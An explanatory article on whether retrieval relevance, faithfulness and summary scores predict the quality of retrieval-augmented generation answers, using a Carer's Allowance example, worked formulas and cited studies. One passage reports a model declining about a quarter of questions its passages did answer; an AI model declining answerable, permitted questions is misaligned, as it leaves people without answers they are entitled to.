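# Do summary and relevance scores predict the quality of retrieval-augmented generation?

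## How retrieval-augmented generation works and which scores are meant to predict its quality

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model. The search engine, called the retriever, finds passages in a document collection that seem relevant to the question. The language model, called the generator, reads those passages and writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. A language model on its own stores its knowledge in its trained weights, where it is hard to inspect or revise. With RAG, people can edit the document collection, and the next answer can draw on the new text.

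Governments now offer such systems to the public. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a RAG chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions. The agency is opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app. Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026) reports that America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees and eligibility.

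Grading the finished answers of a retrieval-augmented generation system takes time and money, so builders often use partial scores that measure how relevant the retrieved passages are or how closely the model sticks to a text it is given. How well these scores predict the quality of the final answer has to be tested, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what each score measures.

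### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a woman in England earns £200 a week after tax and asks a government chatbot whether she can claim Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. The current GOV.UK page, *Carer's Allowance*, lists an earnings limit of £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses, so the right answer is yes, if she meets the other conditions.

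GOV.UK Chat does much of its work before a user types anything. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. According to the record of the system that DSIT, the British science and technology department, published in October 2025, filters cut these to about 100,000, mainly to keep out personal data, and software then splits each remaining page at its headings. This produces roughly 700,000 chunks, the short passages that the system searches.

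An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The question becomes a vector too. In the common design that Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, describe, the similarity of a question $x$ and a passage $d$ is the dot product of their vectors,

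$$\text{sim}(x,d)=E_q(x)^\top E_p(d),$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for questions and passages. The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest values. A question about a part-time job can match a passage about "earnings" although the two share no words. It can also match a passage about the wrong benefit.

Because vector similarity is a rough guide, many systems re-rank the retrieved passages. Oche and colleagues describe a slower model that processes the question and each passage together and gives the pair a new score. GOV.UK Chat also weights passages by document type, which favours more current pages.

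The system then keeps a few passages, typically three to five, and adds them to the generator's prompt. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, write this step as $y=\mathcal{G}(\tau,q,C)$, where the generator $\mathcal{G}$ turns an instruction $\tau$, the question $q$ and the set of chunks $C$ into an answer $y$. A chunk can mislead the generator if it lacks the text around it. On the Carer's Allowance page, a claimant must meet eight conditions, the last of which is the £204 earnings limit. A chunk that began halfway down the list would give the generator the limit with no sign of the earlier conditions. GOV.UK Chat sends each chunk with a description of its page and the headings above it, which restores some of that context.

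In the last step, the model writes an answer with citations. In GOV.UK Chat, the model is instructed to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and to cite what it uses. If the guidance doesn't cover the whole question, the model gives a partial answer. An automatic check screens the response before the user sees it. The citations link to the pages used for the answer, and the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) presents them as a way for users to check an answer before acting on it.

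The pipeline described so far is linear, meaning that it searches once and then writes one answer. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with iterative pipelines, in which the model examines the retrieved documents, identifies gaps, writes new queries and searches again. Because the generator in an iterative pipeline can read documents from more than one search, the quality of a single ranked list describes less of what it reads.

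### Reading passages that the reader did not choose

The generator in a RAG system does reading comprehension, a task older than RAG in which a model answers a question from a given text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests this with more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of the accompanying passage, so the model always has the text it needs. A RAG generator instead works from whatever the retriever picked, where the answer may be missing, out of date or surrounded by text that almost answers the question.

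In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) found that their reading model gave exactly the right answer to 69.5% of SQuAD questions when it had the right paragraph. The figure fell to 49.4% when the model had the right article but wasn't told which paragraph to read, and to 27.1% when it had to answer from all of Wikipedia, using a retriever that returned five articles per question. Yet the answer text appeared somewhere in those five articles for 77.8% of the questions. A builder who multiplied 77.8% by 49.4% would expect about 38% of answers to be correct, well above the actual 27.1%.

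Chen and colleagues blame many of the errors on sentences that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. They also attribute a large part of the drop to the questions, because crowdworkers wrote them while looking at one paragraph, and some are ambiguous without it. Current language models are far better at reading comprehension than this one was, so the size of the drop is mostly of historical interest. Still, the end result was poor despite respectable component scores of 69.5 and 77.8.

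A system can also answer correctly when its retrieval score is zero. On Natural Questions, a set of open-domain questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. The generator could use facts stored in its weights or clues in passages that didn't state the answer.

Newer reading tests try to reproduce the conditions a generator faces in real use. Itai and colleagues wrote 114 questions about fictional companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory, and mixed passages containing the evidence with related passages that did not. In nearly half the items they removed all the evidence, so the correct response was to decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, correctly declined 95% of these items in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined, on average, about 26% of the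 questions that its passages did answer. A test that always supplies the right passage cannot measure whether a model declines when the evidence is missing.

### Scores on the passages

The scores in use fall into three groups, based on whether the grader examines the retrieved passages, compares the output with its source text, or compares the answer with the correct one.

Relevance scores measure only the retriever, based on the passages it returns. A person or a language model labels each passage as relevant or not to the question, or grades its relevance on a scale, and a formula summarises where the relevant passages appear in the results. Studies define "relevant" differently. In some, a passage only has to be about the question, while Chen and colleagues checked whether the answer text appeared in the results.

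*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formulas. Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first $k$ results. Precision@k is the share of those $k$ results that are relevant. With $R_k$ for the first $k$ results and $R^*$ for the relevant passages in the collection,

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{|R_k\cap R^*|}{|R^*|},\qquad \text{Precision@}k=\frac{|R_k\cap R^*|}{k}.$$

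Order within the first $k$ makes no difference to either. It does to nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which divides the relevance of each passage by a number that grows with its rank, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible ordering:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}.$$

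For the carer's question, a retriever might return these five passages from the GOV.UK page:

| Rank | Passage | Relevance | $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eligibility conditions, with the £204 limit | 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | State Pension rule, with an £86.45 threshold | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | What counts as earnings and expenses | 1 | 2.000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Rule for two people who share the care | 0 | 2.322 | 0 |
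| 5 | Carer's Credit for people who do not qualify | 0 | 2.585 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5. The ideal order would put both relevant passages at the top, for a total of 1 + 1/1.585 = 1.631, so nDCG is 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.92. If these are the only relevant passages in the collection, recall@5 is 1 and precision@5 is 0.4. If the two relevant passages were at ranks 4 and 5 instead, nDCG would drop to 0.50, but recall and precision would not change. The lower nDCG does not necessarily mean worse answers from a generator that reads all five passages.

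None of these formulas penalises repetition. If a retriever returned five copies of the £204 rule and a judge marked them all relevant, the list would have a perfect nDCG, but the generator would still lack the definition of earnings. Samuel and colleagues therefore separate relevance-based scores from coverage-based ones, which measure how many different pieces of the required information a list contains.

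### Scores on the output

Faithfulness scores compare an output with the text that the model had in front of it. The usual procedure splits the output into single claims, checks each against the text and reports the supported share:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims that the text supports}}{\text{all claims in the output}}.$$

A language model usually splits the answer into claims and checks them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-5.1 as judge and asks for one-sentence answers, partly to reduce the number of claims to check. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy, uses faithfulness as its generator score because nobody has to write reference answers for it.

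Faithfulness also applies to summaries, where the given text is the document to summarise. Summary evaluations often report a hallucination rate, the share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim. This rate can differ sharply from average faithfulness. If ten summaries contain ten claims each, and one claim in every summary is unsupported, average faithfulness is 0.9 and the hallucination rate is 100%. If all ten unsupported claims are in one summary, the average is still 0.9, but the rate is 10%. A 2023 claim that such a summary score also rates models for use in RAG systems is based on the similarity between summarisation and RAG.

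End-to-end scores grade the finished answer against a standard of truth or completeness from outside the system. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is the same as an accepted reference answer, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It suits one-word facts, but it would mark "£204 a week" wrong if the reference were "£204". For longer answers, a human or automated judge can compare the meaning with the reference, or count how many nuggets the answer contains. A nugget is one small piece of information that a complete answer should include, and nugget coverage is the share of nuggets found. Some schemes also require a citation to the correct source.

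Toolkits often mix the families. *ragR* (2026), a software package, reports four scores: context precision and context recall for the passages, and faithfulness and answer relevance for the response. According to the package's description, the four together separate retrieval failures from generation failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also uses such scores to suggest repairs, recommending better re-ranking when recall is high and faithfulness is low. But all four scores can be computed without checking whether the response is true. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* measures answer relevance by generating questions that would fit the answer and measuring their similarity to the real question, and "No, the limit is £151" fits the carer's question as well as "Yes, the limit is £204".

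### A faithful answer can be wrong

That wrong answer appears in an older official copy of the benefit guide, also headed *Carer's Allowance*, which gives the earnings limit as £151 a week. Which?'s *Carer's Allowance explained* lists the limit as £151 in 2024–25, £196 in 2025–26 and £204 in 2026–27. The Department for Work and Pensions' memo to its decision makers, *Rates for Income Tax, UC Benefit Rates and Social Security Contributions* (2026), dates the latest increase to 6 April 2026.

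If the retriever returns the old guide and the generator repeats it exactly, the carer will read that she earns too much at £200 a week. The passage supports every claim in the answer, so faithfulness is 1. A judge who asks whether the passage is about the earnings limit will mark it relevant. Both component scores are perfect, but the answer may lead her to miss out on a benefit she is entitled to.

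If the generator ignores the old guide and answers £204 from its training, the answer is correct but unfaithful. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering inside companies, scores correctness and faithfulness separately. Under its scoring, a response that properly admits to missing evidence is faithful, but it still counts as incorrect if the question was answerable.

Some evaluations add a freshness score, which checks whether an answer reflects the most recent valid source. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness, its word for faithfulness, separately from factual accuracy and factual completeness. It judges accuracy against GOV.UK, which is reasonable for a government chatbot, though government guidance can also be flawed. According to Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance*, the Department for Work and Pensions is reviewing overpayments from 2015 to 2025 because an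 investigation found its guidance on earnings unclear.

Most RAG scores measure only whether the source text supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses "faithfulness" more strictly, to mean that the cited text actually caused the answer. If a model recalls £204 from training and then attaches a link to the current page, the page supports the answer, but the answer isn't faithful in this sense because the page didn't cause it.

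### Correlation at three levels

To find out whether a component score predicts answer quality, researchers collect pairs of numbers, a component score $x$ and an end-to-end score $y$, and compute how closely they move together. Pearson's coefficient,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's takes every pair of items, counts how many both scores put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs (ties need a small correction).

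The choice of correlation measure can change the conclusion. Three systems with retrieval scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and answer scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90 have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 and a Kendall correlation of 1. Swapping the two lowest answer scores changes each by only 0.01, but it lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.85 and the Kendall correlation to 0.33. The swap doesn't matter to a builder who only wants the best system, because the third system still has the highest scores. A high correlation also doesn't show that the systems are good, since retrieval and answer scores can correlate perfectly across poor systems.

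What the pairs stand for matters more than the formula for the correlation. At the query level, each pair belongs to one question or one set of passages, and the correlation shows whether better passages go with better answers. At the system level, each pair holds one system's average scores. At the model level, each pair belongs to one language model, and the correlation is usually used to check whether models that do well on one test, such as summarising, also do well on another, such as answering from retrieved passages.

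A score can succeed at one level and fail at another. In this invented example each cell gives a retrieval score, then an answer score:

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

The systems' average retrieval scores correlate perfectly with their average answer quality, so an engineer could use the retrieval score to choose the best system. Within each system, however, the correlation across questions is −1, so an engineer who used the score to flag doubtful answers would flag the wrong ones. This could happen if question 1 were about a well-known fact that was hard to find in the collection but easy for the generator to recall. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of 0.73, which doesn't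 reveal the negative correlation within each system.

Even "query level" can refer to two comparisons. Samuel and colleagues, who call queries "topics", ask whether a better ranked list for a specific query leads to a better response. This compares entries down a column of the table, where the correlation is 1. The other comparison is across queries, along a row, where the correlation is −1.

### The claim that a cheap score can stand in

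Builders who rely on component scores assume that an easily computed score for one part can replace running and grading the whole system. Samuel and colleagues give three reasons why such a substitute would be useful. Running complete pipelines takes computing time. Relevance labels on documents can be reused with a new retriever, whereas newly generated answers need new grading. Generators also add noise, because different models can write different answers from the same passages. In one experiment, Samuel and colleagues had 15 retrieval set-ups, four pipelines and 19 topics. Running every combination produces 1,140 reports to grade, while the retrieval scores need only 15 ranked lists per topic and one set of labels.

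They claim only that coverage-based retrieval scores can substitute for measuring how much of the required information the answers contain. The claim leaves out faithfulness, which they attribute to the generation stage. Builders often also want a retrieval score to indicate whether answers are correct, or a summary score to identify the right language model to install. Choosing a retriever requires system-level correlation, and choosing a language model requires model-level correlation. Warning the carer that her particular answer is doubtful requires correlation across questions within the system she is using.

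## Why a good component score may or may not lead to good answers

The carer can get a correct answer in two ways. The retriever may find passages that settle her question, and the generator may read them properly. Or the passages may fall short, and the generator may still produce the right figure, from memory or by luck. Every correct answer belongs to one of these cases, so a system's accuracy is

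$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{sufficient})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{sufficient})+P(\text{insufficient})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{insufficient}).$$

Overall accuracy is $sa+(1-s)b$, where $s$ is the share of questions with sufficient passages, $a$ is accuracy on those questions and $b$ is accuracy on the rest.

Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be true. The old benefit guide with the £151 limit is sufficient for the carer's question, so the error it causes lowers $a$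 but doesn't change $s$.

### Which term each score measures

Relevance scores estimate $s$ only loosely. Suppose an answer requires four facts and the top ten passages contain two of them. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) computes two scores that differ in such a case. Coverage is 50%, but perfect recall is zero because it gives credit only when the passages contain every needed fact. Perfect recall more closely approximates sufficiency. Neither score measures what the generator does with the passages.

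Reading and summarisation tests come closest to estimating $a$, but they tend to overestimate it because the text they supply usually lacks the irrelevant text that a retriever brings in. Faithfulness scores don't measure correctness, whether they come from summaries or a live system, and a live system's score also averages over questions with sufficient and insufficient passages. Almost no commonly used test measures $b$.

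Joren and colleagues measured every term for several 2024 models on 115 difficult questions. By human labels, the passages sufficed for 54.8% of them.

| Model | Correct, sufficient passages | Correct, insufficient passages | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 23.1% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 9.6% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 9.6% | 50.4% |

Of these three models, GPT-4o would come last on a test that always supplied the evidence, but it comes first overall because it did better when evidence was lacking. Although its lead over Claude is only five questions, too few to rank the two with any confidence, the reversal shows how much a model's rank can depend on $b$.

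The formula treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, but the carer would be better off with "I can't tell" than with a false "no". When the passages were insufficient, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash was right slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro (7.7% against 9.6%) but wrong less than half as often (19.2% against 40.4%).

### A retriever with better recall can lose

Take two invented systems that answer the same questions with the same language model but different retrievers:

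| System | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.620 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.654 |

System A finds sufficient passages more often, and out of 1,000 questions it answers 34 fewer correctly. The difference splits exactly into three parts, where a bar means the average of the two systems:

$$P_A-P_B=(s_A-s_B)(\bar a-\bar b)+\bar s\,(a_A-a_B)+(1-\bar s)(b_A-b_B).$$

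A's lead in sufficiency adds 0.08 × 0.675 = 0.054 to its overall accuracy. Its lower accuracy with sufficient passages subtracts 0.76 × 0.10 = 0.076, and its lower accuracy without them subtracts 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012. A's overall accuracy is therefore 0.034 lower, but a retrieval score reflects only the gain of 0.054.

Distracting passages could produce this pattern. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, show a language model one irrelevant passage $p$, tell it to decline if the passage doesn't answer question $q$, and compute the probability that it answers anyway:

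$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p).$$

In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The small model Falcon-3-3B had a passage that pointed to the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and another, written by a different model, that mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* but described its connection to the song as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

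Stronger retrievers tend to return more distracting passages, probably because the features that make a retriever rank a wrong passage highly also mislead the generator. Amiraz and colleagues found that re-ranking made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting on average. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, compared e5, a retriever that uses embeddings, with the older keyword method BM25. Recall@40 was 0.90 for e5 and 0.73 for BM25, but the wrong passages from e5 harmed the answers more.

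System A may therefore find the evidence more often but also retrieve more convincing mistakes alongside it, which lowers $a$. When it doesn't find sufficient evidence, such mistakes can displace an answer stored in the model's weights, which lowers $b$.

A ten-point gap in $a$ is probably unrealistic. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) compares strongly and weakly distracting sets of passages. Each set has one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, so standard retrieval scores are the same for both kinds. Accuracy differed by 5 to 9 points, depending on the model. The sets were built to be extremes, and two real retrievers would probably differ less. If System A's accuracy with sufficient passages were within about 5.7 points of B's, A would win.

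Length is another possible explanation, since any extra text might hurt. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) holds the number and length of passages fixed. When unrelated passages replaced 15 of 19 similar-looking ones, the small model Phi-2's share of exactly right answers rose from 24.5% to 30.5%. This suggests that similar-looking passages do harm beyond the effect of length. However, Phi-2 reached 52.5% with the right passage alone, so most of the loss remained after the swap.

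### Where the prediction breaks down

Distraction is one reason a good component score may not lead to a good answer. Other reasons arise at each stage between the question and the reply.

Retrieval adds little when the model already knows the answer. If $b$ is close to $a$, $\bar a-\bar b$ is small, and even a large gain in sufficiency barely raises accuracy. On the 115 difficult questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was 74.5 points higher with sufficient passages than without. On HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that often require facts from two articles, the gap was 18 points (67.5% against 49.4%). Making the passages sufficient for another tenth of the questions would add about 7.5 points on the difficult questions and 1.8 on HotpotQA, if the newly covered questions resembled the old ones.

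Memory is not the only source of correct answers without evidence. Joren and colleagues list yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and passages that supply one missing link in a chain the model can otherwise complete. To separate what retrieval adds from what the model could do alone, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, define the utility of a set of passages as a relative gain:

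$$U=\frac{\text{quality with passages}-\text{quality without}}{\text{quality without}}.$$

If a model scores 0.60 alone and 0.66 with passages, the passages have a utility of 0.10, which is the relative improvement. Passages that make the answer worse have negative utility, even if they are relevant. The study measures an answer's quality by its similarity to documents that assessors judged relevant, so high utility doesn't guarantee a true answer.

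Passages can also repeat one another. In the company filings that Cho and Lee studied, 63.2% of facts also appear in another passage, compared with 1.4% in their Wikipedia sample. For questions that needed one fact from the filings, a strong retriever found it in its top ten 90.1% of the time. If it found each of four facts independently at that rate, it would find all four about 66% of the time. It actually did so 8.5% of the time, and Cho and Lee attribute the gap to near-duplicates that fill the list with facts it already contains. Repetition can also make a retriever's score too low. If the labels credit only the passage used to write the question, a retriever that returns an equally good copy scores lower, even though the generator receives the same information.

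The retriever can also find evidence that the generator never receives, because many systems filter or compress passages before they build the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* describes a multi-step question for which a quality check meant to improve the answer removed 14 of 15 chunks. A retrieval score computed before this step does not reflect what the step removes.

A model can receive the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. In tests by Jin and colleagues, answer accuracy stayed below retrieval recall no matter how many passages they supplied. *RAGGED* (2024) compares the neural retriever ColBERT with BM25. On questions that need one fact, recall was 19 points higher with ColBERT, and the answer score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was 9 points higher. On questions that need several facts, recall was 15 points higher but the answers improved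 much less, which suggests that the models had trouble combining the facts they were given.

Finally, a model can read a source correctly and still give a wrong answer because the source is false, as with the old benefit guide. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) presents a fact-checking test that includes misleading documents. One system retrieved a misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it retrieved one document per claim, and at least one misleading document for 44.8% of claims when it retrieved five. A builder who retrieves more documents to improve recall therefore also exposes the model to more misleading ones.

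### When a component score has to predict well

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every system, and $a$ is larger than $b$, then accuracy is $b+s(a-b)$, which rises linearly with $s$. A score that measures sufficiency exactly therefore correlates perfectly with accuracy. A builder could come close to these conditions by comparing retrievers that feed the same number of passages to the same generator, provided that every retrieved passage reaches the generator and the retrievers' wrong passages are equally distracting.

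Trappolini and colleagues retrieved 25 passages per question and found at least one relevant passage for 87% of the questions. A perfect reader, which always used the relevant passage and declined to answer when there was none, would also score 87%. Real models scored between 72% and 78% when the prompt contained the five passages with the highest relevance labels.

The link between retrieval scores and accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. Trappolini and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the prompt contains a relevant passage, which sets $b$ to zero and strengthens the link. This rule makes sense for a system that must support what it tells people, but the link should be weaker if every true answer counts.

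If two language models read the same passages, the retriever's success rate $s$ is the same for both, and their accuracy differs by $s(a_A-a_B)+(1-s)(b_A-b_B)$, where $a$ is a model's accuracy with the needed evidence and $b$ its accuracy without it. A reading test therefore ranks the models correctly if the better reader is no worse without evidence, or if the retriever nearly always succeeds. A fully faithful answer must be correct if the passages are true and sufficient and the answer responds to the question.

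Such conditions are hard to maintain because $a$ and $b$ aren't fixed properties of a model. A better retriever may succeed on questions that are also harder to read, in which case $a$ would fall as $s$ rises. Builders also tend to change several parts at once, and the effects overlap. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, three retrieval improvements were expected to raise nDCG by 47% together, based on their separate gains, but the combined system gained 17%. This was partly, it seems, because two of the techniques did some of the same filtering. If retrieval gains don't add up on a retrieval score, there is little reason to expect them to add up in answer quality.

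### Traps in reading a correlation

Most studies correlate a component score with answer quality rather than measuring $s$, $a$ and $b$ separately. The correlation depends partly on which systems the researchers chose.

A wide spread of systems makes a score look good and a narrow spread makes it look useless. In the simplest pipeline that Samuel and colleagues tested on requests for long reports, a coverage-based retrieval score correlated at 0.81 with the share of nuggets that the answers contained and properly cited. The 15 retrieval set-ups ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 on that score. Without the three weakest, the range is 0.58 to 0.72 and the correlation drops to about 0.09. Some drop is unavoidable. If the spread of scores shrinks by a factor $k$ while the slope and the noise stay the same, a correlation $r$ becomes

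$$r'=\frac{kr}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}},$$

so halving the spread turns 0.81 into 0.57. The high figure is the right one for a builder who wants to avoid a bad retriever. For someone with a shortlist of good ones, the low figure is nearer the mark, though 12 set-ups are too few to pin it down.

Comparisons across language models have a different problem because stronger models do better at nearly everything. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, accuracy with sufficient passages and accuracy with insufficient ones correlate above 0.99 across the four models that Joren and colleagues list. Much of it comes from Gemma 27B, which was far behind the others on both. The correlation doesn't show that skill at using evidence produces skill at answering without enough of it. A summarisation score could likewise predict RAG quality just because stronger models do better on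 both, and a mathematics test might predict it equally well.

Partial correlation checks for this by removing what a third score $z$, here a test of general ability, has in common with the other two:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose summarisation and RAG scores correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.90 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between them is (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19 = −0.05. The summarisation score would still help a builder who knew nothing else about the models, but it would add almost nothing for one who already had a ranking by general ability.

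Small samples are the commonest trap. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error is about the same size everywhere:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With 15 systems, the standard error of $z$ is 1/√12 = 0.289, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.289 = 0.566 on either side of $z$. Finally, $r=\tanh z$ converts the ends of the interval back into correlations. The correlation of 0.29 below is the one Samuel and colleagues found for the same retrieval score in an iterative pipeline.

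| $r$ | $z$ | Interval for $z$ | 95% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.127 | 0.561 to 1.693 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| 0.29 | 0.299 | −0.267 to 0.864 | −0.26 to 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.81 is clearly positive, but it could be moderate or nearly perfect. The correlation of 0.29 is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one, and distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero would take 47 systems. The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.51 and 0.70. The correlations differ by about two standard errors, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, that comparison assumes independent samples, and both pipelines used the same 15 set-ups.

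Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 15 unrelated systems. The set-ups combine five first-stage retrievers with one of two re-rankers or none, so many of them share a retriever or a re-ranker.

### The sizes of the terms

The decomposition holds for any system, whatever the numbers are, so it can't tell a builder whether distraction costs one point or ten. Cho and Lee ran GPT-5 Mini on four document collections, and the figures below are averages over nine retrievers:

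| Collection | Perfect recall@10 | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.9% | 73.7% | 80.8% |
| Company filings | 42.5% | 42.3% | 55.9% |
| US law | 34.8% | 26.1% | 45.8% |
| Patents | 60.6% | 25.0% | 58.4% |

The share of questions with perfect recall is 18 points higher on patents than on company filings, but accuracy is only 2.5 points higher. The model was less accurate on patents without retrieval, and it also made poorer use of the evidence. On questions where the retriever found all the evidence and the model could not have answered without it, the model was right 71.3% of the time on patents and 82% to 83% on filings and law.

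The model could answer 73.7% of the Wikipedia questions without retrieval. Surprisingly, when the retrieved passages for these questions were incomplete, it was right only 9.6% of the time, compared with roughly half the time on the other collections. Most often it declined to answer.

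## How well automated judges of relevance and consistency agree with people

Relevance and faithfulness scores both depend on a grader, and people grade slowly. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, six contractors take two to four weeks to label the passages for one typical task (Soboroff, 2024, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*). Language models now do much of the grading, and their mistakes limit what the scores can predict.

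If the mistakes are random, the limit has a formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the component score and the answer score, meaning the share of each score's variation that reflects real differences rather than grading error. If retrieval quality and answer quality truly correlate at 0.80, and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.51.

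Systematic grading errors can raise or lower the correlation between passage scores and answer scores. If one model grades both the passages and the answers, and misapplies the same rule both times, the correlation will be too high.

### How a model grades a passage

Many later studies use the open-source judge that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built by copying a method from Microsoft's Bing search engine. A language model (GPT-4o in their tests) receives the question, one passage and four definitions:

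- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the question
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the question
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
- 3: it is entirely about the question and contains the exact answer

The prompt then breaks the task into steps. The model considers what the searcher probably wants, rates how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and weighs these factors to choose one whole number. It outputs only that number. The prompt contains no graded examples.

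For the carer's question, the State Pension rule would probably get a 1. The list of eligibility conditions includes the £204 limit alongside seven other conditions, so it might get a 2 or a 3. The old guide with the £151 limit could get the same grade, because the prompt doesn't include today's date or any mention of a newer page.

### How a checker tests an answer

A faithfulness checker usually splits the output into single claims and tests each against the source. For example, "Yes, because you earn under £204 a week and care for at least 35 hours" contains one claim about earnings and one about hours. Splitting can drop a necessary qualifier, as when "the limit is £204 after tax" becomes "the limit is £204".

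Small errors in judging individual claims add up if one unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole output. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another. If the score is the share of claims accepted, a completely faithful answer with ten claims will score 0.95 on average, close to the correct score of 1. But the chance that the checker rejects at least one claim is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, so a hallucination rate based on whole outputs would wrongly include about that share of such answers. Some checkers grade the whole output at once instead of splitting it into claims.

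Either a trained detector or a prompted model can compare an output with its source. A trained detector is usually a small model fine-tuned on labelled pairs of texts. Early detectors relied on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Because people had labelled few hallucinations, the detector MiniCheck was trained on artificial ones written by GPT-4. Vectara's detector HHEM-2.1-Open has only 110 million parameters, so it can check many outputs with little compute.

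A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the output and an instruction to look for unsupported claims. It needs no special training, but its accuracy depends on the instruction's wording. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with different prompts. On meeting summaries, changing the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 72B from 68.8% to 83.4%.

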